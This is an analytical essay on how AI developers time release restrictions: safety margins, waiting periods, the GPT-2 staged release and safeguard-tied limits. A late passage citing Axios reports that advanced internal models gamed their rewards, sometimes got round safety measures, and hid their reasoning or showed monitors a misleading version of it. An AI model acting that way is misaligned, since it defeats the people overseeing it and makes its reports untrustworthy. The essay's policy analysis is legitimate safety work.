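Anthropic's current policy applies to internal use and covers, at a minimum, any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the reports cover other internal models when Anthropic itself determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The 30-day deadline runs from that determination rather than from the first day of use, so a slow assessment postpones it.

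In practice Anthropic has sometimes gone further. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company restricted its own use of one frontier model while it ran more tests and improved its monitoring. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) includes a passage in which Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Under such a law, starting internal use would itself trigger an assessment, even if nobody had noticed that the model was dangerous.

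The same delay affects publication. A company could publish a paper on a new training method before it knows what the resulting model can do. If it wants to stop publishing once its models become dangerous, it should probably hold back papers about a model's training until it has tested that model.

### Gains that arrive after the decision

People can find ways to make a model more capable after its developer has tested it thoroughly and correctly decided that it is safe to release, even if its weights never change. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of improvement: tools such as a web browser, better prompting, better scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and generating better data for further training.

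These techniques help with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". If giving a model a browser raises its score as much as training it with five times the compute would, the gain is five. Most of the improvements they surveyed had gains above five, and some above twenty. They were also fairly cheap to develop, with fine-tuning typically costing less than one per cent as much as the original training.

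This is an early estimate based on a review of published results, not new experiments, and the gain varies a lot between tasks. Later evidence also suggests that the gains can be large. A scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's result on a coding task, and reinforcement learning separates o3 from GPT-4o, though few outsiders could afford reinforcement learning on that scale.

Anthropic tried to allow for some of this in its policies. The 2023 version counted a model as dangerous if it could reach the threshold with extra work costing less than one per cent of the original training cost. The 2025 version left some margin in case someone stole or fine-tuned a model in the months after testing. Anthropic acknowledged that estimating these effects was "very difficult", and it did not promise to anticipate surprising advances in widely accessible techniques.

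The developer of a hosted model can test it again when a new technique appears, and act on the result. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would stop offering a model to new customers if the model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Governments can also act late. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been unavailable for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls.

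With open weights, the developer can repeat the test but can't act on the result. Anyone who finds a better scaffold or training method can apply it to the published weights, even years after release. Davidson and colleagues also note that such improvements may be hard to govern because so many people can make them.

A developer might publish weights that are a factor of six below the dangerous level, measured in effective compute. A fivefold improvement would reduce that margin to a factor of 1.2, and a twentyfold improvement would take the model to more than three times the dangerous level. Two fivefold improvements would multiply to 25 if they were independent, but in practice they would probably overlap.

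Anthropic wrote in both 2023 and 2025 that if it released the weights of a model above its threshold, its red-teaming requirements might be "difficult or impossible" to meet. Google's more permissive framework allows a dangerous model to have less protection against theft of its weights if the company judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. To judge that well, Google would have to estimate how much anyone will ever be able to improve the model, which nobody can do reliably.

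### Working out the safety margin

A developer can allow for delay by setting its trigger below the dangerous level. The size of this safety margin depends on how fast ability grows and how long the response takes. Suppose that ability, measured in effective compute, doubles every *T* months, and that *L* months pass between a model reaching the trigger level and the safeguards being in place. During the delay, the ability of the company's best model grows by a factor of

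2^(*L*/*T*)

If *D* is the dangerous level, the safeguards will be ready just in time if the trigger sits at

*D* / 2^(*L*/*T*)

If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(8/4) = 4 during the eight-month delay in the earlier example, so the trigger should be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If progress becomes twice as fast, ability doubles every two months and the factor is 2^(8/2) = 16, so the trigger should be set at a sixteenth of that level. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is a practical reason to consider the faster case.

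| Total delay | Ability doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

Doubling the speed of progress squares the factor, and halving the delay cancels this effect. When progress speeds up, a company has to test more often or respond faster to keep the same margin.

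Testing according to growth in ability as well as the calendar shortens the delay when ability grows quickly. If ability doubles every four months, a fourfold rise takes eight months, so the six-month test in Anthropic's 2025 policy comes first. If ability doubles every two months, a fourfold rise takes only four months, and the company tests sooner. The total delay is then six months, compared with eight under calendar testing alone, and the necessary factor is 8 instead of 16.

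A margin that is too small or too large does harm. If a company needs eight months to respond but allows only a factor of 4, and ability doubles every two months, it will have four months and will be four months late. If it allows a factor of 16 and ability doubles every four months, it will restrict its models 16 months before the danger arrives, which is eight months earlier than it needs to. During those extra months it would withhold useful models for no benefit, while its competitors might still release theirs.

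Anthropic's 2023 policy included a margin of this kind. The company designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. It wanted this buffer because developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a model partway through training takes effort, and serious tests can take a long time. The buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, so training could continue during testing.

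In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test, and its effective compute then grows fourfold before the next, leaving only a factor of 6/4 = 1.5. If a training run lasts 90 days at a steady pace, the last 1.5-fold rise takes 30 days, from day 60 to day 90. Anthropic would have had about a month to run the tests and decide, which its later policy considered ideal.

The sixfold buffer was also partly an aspiration. Anthropic's 2024 review found that the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish it, and that current techniques could not predict it with confidence. The company had instead relied on observation and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal because models' abilities were then improving fairly smoothly. A developer can compare the effective compute of two models it has trained, but it doesn't know how much more would make a model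 with a given test score dangerous.

Google's framework describes a similar idea in words. Its "early warning evaluations" have alert thresholds that should trigger if a model might reach a dangerous level before Google's next risk assessment. If progress suggests that the buffer between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is too small, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold. This ties the buffer to the speed of progress, as the formula does, which seems better than using a fixed number. But Google doesn't say how large the buffer is, so outsiders can't check whether it is large enough.

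The formula applies most directly to internal use and theft, where the danger exists as soon as the model does. A company that always finishes its tests before a release needs a different margin for the release. If people could improve the finished model by a factor of *G* before the company can act again, the release threshold should be *D*/*G*. For a hosted model, *G* covers only the improvements people could make before the company next tests the model and responds. If *G* were 2, the company could release anything up to half the dangerous level. For open weights, *G* has to cover every improvement anyone might make later. If it were 20, the threshold would be a twentieth of the dangerous level. The developer also loses the ability to monitor use of open weights, which is a separate reason to lower their threshold further.

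### Waiting periods

A developer can also slow its own progress while it tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation include a speed limit to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement. The limit would be a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to lengthen the period substantially.

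Anthropic will voluntarily try a shorter version. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which Amodei calls an experiment and a "first small step".

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave a month as the ideal time for testing a model and deciding what to do. Fourteen days is about half that, so researchers could start using a new model to build the next one before the company knew how dangerous the new model was. A period of 60 to 90 days would cover the month of testing and leave another month or two for safeguards.

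A waiting period also reduces the necessary safety margin if it slows progress. Suppose that each generation of models takes four months and doubles in ability, and that research stops during the wait. The table shows how an eight-month delay affects the margin.

| Waiting period | Time for ability to double | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 |
| 14 days | 4.5 months | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 6 months | 2.5 |
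| 90 days | 7 months | 2.2 |

These reductions are the largest a company could achieve under those assumptions. In reality, its researchers would keep working with the previous model and have ideas ready to try when the wait ended.

Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a model of AI progress to estimate how much a wait would slow development. If companies observed a 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Lifland describes all these figures as medians of wide ranges, and supports the idea of a wait but wants a longer one.

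Häggström, a mathematician, is much less impressed. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the company would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers this far too little when the company could stop altogether. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same.

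Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. By Lifland's estimates, even a 90-day wait would provide less than half a year, which is a small gain by Amodei's own standard. The 14-day wait may be more valuable as practice, since a company has to work out which uses of a model count as capabilities research and how to enforce the ban on them.

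It would also have to decide what counts as a new model. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume, generously, that it applies to every incremental improvement. A company that improved its model a little each week might never produce a version that clearly advanced the frontier, so it could end up with a far better model without ever waiting. A rule based on the total improvement since the last wait would avoid this. The ban also covers only one use, so Anthropic can still run a model in tests during the 14 days. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests.

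### The six-week training delay

Anthropic also moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. It moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models, some of them to alignment projects. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision.

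ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his reasons for calling the delay substantial. The leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay could therefore equal a large part of Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival.

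The effect looks far smaller when measured by how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland's group estimates a median delay of two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. The main reason is that Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues. Staff can keep improving methods and running experiments, and pretraining will benefit from what they learn when it begins in January. A company that paused all its capabilities research for six weeks would presumably delay dangerous capabilities by much more.

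Both judgements can be right. The delay may set Anthropic back six weeks against its competitors while hardly changing when the danger arrives. It could still help, because the company is doing some of the safeguards work before the new model exists. If that work would otherwise have taken six weeks after a dangerous test result, doing it in advance shortens *L* by about a month and a half. If *L* was originally eight months, with a doubling every two months, the necessary margin would fall from 16 to about 10.

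How much of that benefit Anthropic gets depends on whether it builds the safeguards the model will turn out to need. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related criticism of an earlier temporary slowdown at the company. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted him asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry and for companies to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls. Amodei has said he will extend the training delay if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety and security by January. Outsiders could judge that decision much better if Anthropic published a list before January of what it intends to have finished by then.

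## Does any trigger fire too late?

Building safeguards in advance helps a developer that knows roughly when it will need them. A developer that plans to be open now and restrict later may not know. The argument against its plan has four premises:

1. Some dangerous abilities arrive without usable warning.
2. Testing a model and deciding what to do take longer than a new ability takes to do harm.
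3. The developer cannot undo what it released or published before the trigger fired.
4. What it published lets others build an equally dangerous model soon afterwards.

If all four are true, a trigger set at the dangerous level fires too late.

The argument also assumes that the developer acts when the trigger fires. That is generous to developers, since PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had dropped its core commitment to pause development if suitable safeguards weren't ready. But a trigger that fires too late would be no better if the developer ignored it.

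### Which kinds of release it affects

A warning is usable if it leaves the developer enough time to respond. Most of the fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues came early enough for a company that needs four months to respond. Nobody can make such a forecast for an ability they haven't thought to look for. But if an ability appears unexpectedly during training, the developer can still find it by testing the finished model before release, provided that somebody thinks to test for it.

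Slow testing can also make a trigger fire too late. A developer can hold a release until the tests are done, but it often uses the model internally and publishes papers on its training methods before then. If the weights are open, outsiders can also keep improving the model after any test.

The premise that a release cannot be undone holds for open weights and papers but mostly fails for hosted services. Anthropic, for example, took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks. A hosted service can still become an irreversible release if its weights leak. Solaiman notes that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

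A trigger can fire in time even though earlier releases can't be undone. If the trigger works, everything the developer released before it fired was below the dangerous level. Old weights become a problem only if others can improve them past that level, and old papers only if others can use them to build something new.

Bostrom's answer about papers was that early publications will have spread widely by the final stage anyway. A simple model shows how early a developer would have to stop. Suppose its followers have the same computing power and know everything it has published. It stops publishing *s* months before its own model reaches the dangerous level, and from then on the followers progress at a fraction *v* of its speed. They reach the same level *s*/*v* months after publication stopped, so they trail the developer by

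*lag* = *s* × (1/*v* − 1)

Bostrom's example needed a six-month lead for safety work. To get it, the developer must stop publishing six months before reaching the dangerous level if its followers work at half its speed, 18 months before at three-quarters, and four and a half years before at nine-tenths. Stopping only at the dangerous level is too late, because the developer then has no lead except the time followers need to reproduce the work. The speeds are invented, and real followers often have less computing power, which gives the leader some time whatever it publishes.

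| | Ability arrives without warning | Testing is too slow | Developer cannot undo it | Others follow soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Only a problem if testers overlook the ability | Not if release waits for the tests | Mostly false, unless the weights leak | To some extent, by training on the model's answers |
| Open weights | Only a problem if testers overlook the ability | True of improvements that outsiders make later | True | True, because they can build on the weights |
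| Published methods | True if the paper appears before the tests | True if the paper appears before the tests | True | True, at a speed that depends on their compute and skill |
| Internal use | True | True | The developer can stop, but cannot undo an escape or a theft | Only if something leaks |

The argument is therefore weak when applied to a hosted service and much stronger when applied to open weights, published methods and internal use. It doesn't depend on all four premises in any row of the table, so it is harder to dismiss than it first looks. For example, showing that developers can forecast most dangerous abilities would do little to address the problem with papers.

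### Too late at the dangerous level

The conclusion applies to a trigger set at the dangerous level. It is a reason to set the trigger lower, by at least as much as capabilities will grow while the developer responds, and even lower for open-weight models.

The argument shows that triggers are useless only if no level is both low enough to leave time to act and high enough to leave anything worth releasing. That may be true of an ability nobody has imagined, because the developer has no measurement to base a lower level on. It is much less plausible for hacking or help with known pathogens, where developers have several tests and years of results.

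Even a late trigger can prevent some harm. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a better model every month, its models become dangerous in January, and its trigger fires in April. Three dangerous models are already public, but the company withholds all the later ones. If the harm is a single engineered pandemic and the January model is good enough to cause it, withholding the later models achieves very little. In cybersecurity it could achieve a lot, because defenders can use the January model to find and repair the flaws it can exploit, and attackers would then want a stronger model.

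### The price of an earlier trigger

A lower trigger means that the developer will withhold more models that would have done no harm. How much lower it should go depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm (withholding a safe model) and *M* the cost of a miss (releasing a dangerous one). Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Withholding is cheaper when

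*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Withhold if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 50 times | 2.0% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for withholding a model is about a 2 per cent chance that it is dangerous. The model in the earlier example passed a fairly good test but still had a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous, so it would stay unreleased. The decision is close, though, because releasing it has an expected loss of 1.2 *F*, where *F* is the loss from a false alarm, and withholding it has an expected loss of 0.98 *F*. Anyone who thought a miss was only 30 times as bad would release it.

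The cut-off also differs between kinds of release. If monitoring and the power to withdraw a hosted model reduce the harm from a miss to a tenth, a miss is only five times as bad as a false alarm. The cut-off then rises to about 17 per cent, and the company could offer the same model as a service. It could also run a second test with independent errors. If the model passed that too, its chance of being dangerous would fall to about 0.5 per cent, below the 2 per cent cut-off for open weights. The false alarm would then have delayed the release only by the few weeks that the second test took.

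A developer might point out that a miss does less harm if a rival will release something equivalent in six months. A false alarm also does less harm in that case, because users will get the benefits from the rival, so the ratio between the two harms may hardly change.

### Who disputes the ratio

Nobody has measured *M* or *F*, and people who favour openness think the usual estimates of both are wrong. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when the risk is unacceptable, the evidence for that risk meets a minimum level of confidence, and no less burdensome measure would reduce it.

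The commentary argues, in part, that *F* is large. If the best models exist only as hosted services, everyone depends on a few companies for a basic technology. A hospital or a small business can't inspect such a model or adapt it freely, and it has to trust the provider's promises about its data. Developers had already shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, which gives some idea of how much people do with open weights.

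The commentary also argues that *M* is smaller than it looks, because others besides the model's developer can stop an attack. Banks can block payments, security firms can repair software, and companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders. This is a good point, and the rule can account for it. If such barriers stopped four out of five attempts, *M* would fall to a fifth of its value, and a ratio of 50 would become 10.

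The demand for confident evidence is harder to accept. The most convincing evidence that an open-weight model is dangerous is misuse after release, when the developer can no longer act on it. The commentary itself concedes that open models may be impossible to withdraw. A developer that waits for confidence is treating an uncertain 5 per cent risk as if it were zero. The commentary's claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages was defensible in August 2025, but it is hard to maintain for hacking after Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws in 2026.

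Bostrom describes drawbacks of secrecy that apply to methods as well as models. Researchers in different companies duplicate each other's work, and people who can't pay for a technology go without it. He also notes that about 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, and that AI-driven vehicles could eventually reduce this to a low level. That is 100,000 deaths a month. If withholding research delayed by one month vehicles that would prevent half of these deaths, 50,000 more people would die. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people, so a false alarm could quite possibly do more harm than a miss.

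Withholding one model will rarely delay a whole technology by a month, and many benefits of a model don't require open weights. If a company offers the model as a service, *F* is only what people lose by not being able to download it. A ratio well above one therefore seems reasonable for weights that might help someone cause a pandemic. The ratio could be much lower for a paper on a general training method that has a small chance of helping a reckless developer and a large chance of helping everybody else.

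A restriction may also last longer than anyone intended. Jack Clark, who helped announce GPT-2 for OpenAI in 2019, looked back five years later and warned that "policy is a ratchet", since governments rarely give back powers once they have them (quoted in Willison, 2024). He also saw a big problem in using imagined future risks to justify acting now. If a temporary restriction becomes permanent, *F* is the value of having the model permanently, rather than the value of getting it a few months earlier.

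### GPT-2, a trigger that fired early

GPT-2 is the best-documented case of a developer withholding a model that turned out to do little visible harm. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write a page of coherent prose, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

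OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, but published a technical paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size. In the announcement, OpenAI quoted its Charter's sentence about reducing publication for safety reasons and suggested that this decision might be an early example.

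The company chose its response without saying how convincing a model's text would have to be before it was too dangerous to release, though it did name the misuses it feared. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss what such models would mean.

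In May, OpenAI adopted a plan it called staged release. It would publish the versions of GPT-2 from smallest to largest and study the effects after each release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's full report on GPT-2, explains that the gaps between releases gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

| Month (2019) | Largest version released | What OpenAI reported |
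|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (first given as 117 million) | Concern about deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | Many others could already train a similar model; partners got access to the larger versions |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; people found its text almost as credible as real news |
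| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse; others had released larger models |

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's articles. In one group, 72 per cent judged them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. (A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist might.) In a later survey, OpenAI reported average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The small last increase made the company more willing to publish the full model. This is the marginal test, and its result always depends on which earlier release is used as the baseline. Measured from the 355-million version, released in May, the increase was more than four times as large.

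Another partner, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and found they could produce propaganda for each ideology. Misuse was possible, but OpenAI found no one misusing the model on any scale. It saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. Anyone who had downloaded the smaller versions of the model could use them unseen.

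OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text. Suppose one article in 100 is machine-written and the detector also correctly identifies 95 per cent of human text. Out of 10,000 articles, it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the others, so only 16 per cent of the flagged articles are machine-written. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, about 91 per cent of the flagged articles in this example would be machine-written.

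Meanwhile, other people rebuilt the model. An undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich with no funding trained a full-sized version and, in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, announced a plan to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. In August, OpenAI could still write that nobody had publicly released a model of that size. Soon afterwards, two graduate students at Brown University put the weights of their own version online. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, explained that OpenAI's strategy of delay relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

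People kept copying GPT-2 long after it had stopped mattering. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the dataset the two students built to replace OpenAI's was still getting almost 500,000 downloads a month. Willison describes how, by May 2024, anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was controversial from the start. Some people compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier without causing disaster. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, replying that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth. It also argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how others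 might misuse what they release.

OpenAI's decision to delay the full version of its text generator was easy to defend under the cost rule, even though the feared harm didn't appear. During the nine-month delay, researchers could use smaller versions and selected partners could study the full one. OpenAI learned how convincing the text was and how poorly detectors worked. Some other developers followed its example. Hugging Face chose not to release the large model, and a group from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of its text generator, Grover.

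But the delay was short mainly because OpenAI had published how the model worked. Withholding the weights after that delayed access by at most nine months, and only because everyone else who could rebuild the model either held back or took that long. A developer facing a real danger would need to withhold the method too.

The plan also lacked a condition for stopping. OpenAI wrote that malicious use or a partner's findings might change its mind, but didn't say how much use or which findings. In November it justified the last stage partly as a chance to complete a test case of staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. Auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results.

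### Designs that need less exact timing

Even with an early trigger, the developer relies on a single point that it can get wrong. Several other designs reduce that reliance.

A developer can withhold every new frontier model until it has good evidence that the model is safe. It then needs no signal to start restricting, and a slow or inconclusive test delays the release instead of letting it through. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei asked for something similar in law, with governments having releases "blocked or reversed" when models fail high safety standards. Governments could block an open-weight release beforehand but could not reverse it.

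In September 2026, OpenAI decided on its own not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks afterwards.

Default restriction can still fail if the developer has evidence only about the dangers it has thought of. It also delays every harmless model until someone finishes the paperwork. A developer could reduce these delays by exempting models clearly weaker than ones already in wide use, since releasing the weaker models can add little risk.

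**Staged and reversible access.** GPT-2's staged release used a different model at each stage, and a developer may learn little about a larger model from a smaller one if abilities rise steeply between them. Developers now more often keep the same model and widen access, from trusted partners to a hosted service and finally to open weights. Each stage then teaches them about the model they are going to release, and they can mostly correct mistakes made at an early stage.

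Anthropic tried this in June with Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out that the separation depends on how well the safeguards work. If users could easily get round them, the public would in effect have the version Anthropic thought too risky to release, though Anthropic could still withdraw the service.

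A developer can agree in advance to withhold a model if any one of several indicators gives cause for concern: its test score, its base model's loss, an expert panel's judgement or an incident during internal use. This catches more dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and adds further tests. Each test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and flags 10 per cent of safe ones, and the tests' errors are independent. In the total, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 50.

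| Number of tests | Dangerous models released | Safe models withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 1,090 |
| 2 | 4 | 171 | 371 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 244 | 284 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 310 | 318 |

With one test, the developer would do better to release nothing, which costs 900. Two or three tests make release worthwhile, but a fourth adds more cost from false alarms than it saves. The benefit depends on the tests failing for different reasons. A loss figure, a hacking trial and a report from staff who use the model are less likely to fail together than several sets of questions from the same team.

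**Limits tied to safeguards.** Under the last design, the permitted level of capability depends on how good the developer's safeguards are. Amodei's November essay proposed putting this into law. The Associated Press quotes him as suggesting that the law could block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Johnson reports that Amodei was also open to limiting the computing power used for AI research, but was more enthusiastic about tying limits to safeguards because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Amodei suggested that a federal body could decide when a pause is warranted.

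Anthropic was already applying a version of this to its own releases. Amodei disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as keeping safety measures in step with development.

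The pause is separate from the six-week delay in pretraining, and is the more interesting decision for thinking about a switch. Anthropic compared what its models could do with what its filters could stop and found the filters too weak, so it didn't have to establish exactly where danger begins. The pause can end when the filters are good enough, which directs effort towards ending it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, before the larger transfer of more than 100.

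It is much less clear how good the filters must be, because Anthropic hasn't given a standard comparable to Meta's requirement that a system safely handle 80 per cent of a set of dangerous requests. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether the filters improved or the company grew impatient. The evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture who now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" could check this if the company gave them a standard.

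Commercial pressure not to pause may be weaker than people expect. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because the essay covered a lot besides the pauses, and investors may have read the pauses as a sign that the next models were very good.

This design offers very little protection for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters. In practice it nearly bans publishing the weights of any model that needs filters, much as OpenAI's and Meta's High thresholds do.

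A further difficulty arises if the safeguards never catch up. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Reinforcement learning had made models better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting round safety measures. The most advanced ones also hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

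The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what most employees think. But they are close to models that outsiders can't examine, and OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If the sources are right, the companies noticed the danger before general release, which is when a release trigger should fire. That would be late for a trigger on internal use, because the models already existed and tests had begun to go wrong.

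Staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the companies would still be using systems they struggle to control, possibly to build stronger ones. Anthropic's spokesperson made much the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." To prevent this risk, a limit tied to safeguards has to cover training and internal use as well.

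Published methods need a different arrangement, since a developer can't filter a paper or offer it on a trial basis. The developer could always wait a year or 18 months after it starts using a technique that makes models more capable before publishing it. Anyone relying on its papers would then always be that far behind, including when its models become dangerous, so nobody would have to predict when that will happen. The delay would hold up outside researchers considerably, even on techniques that turn out to be harmless. The developer could exempt findings that help others test models or make them safer.
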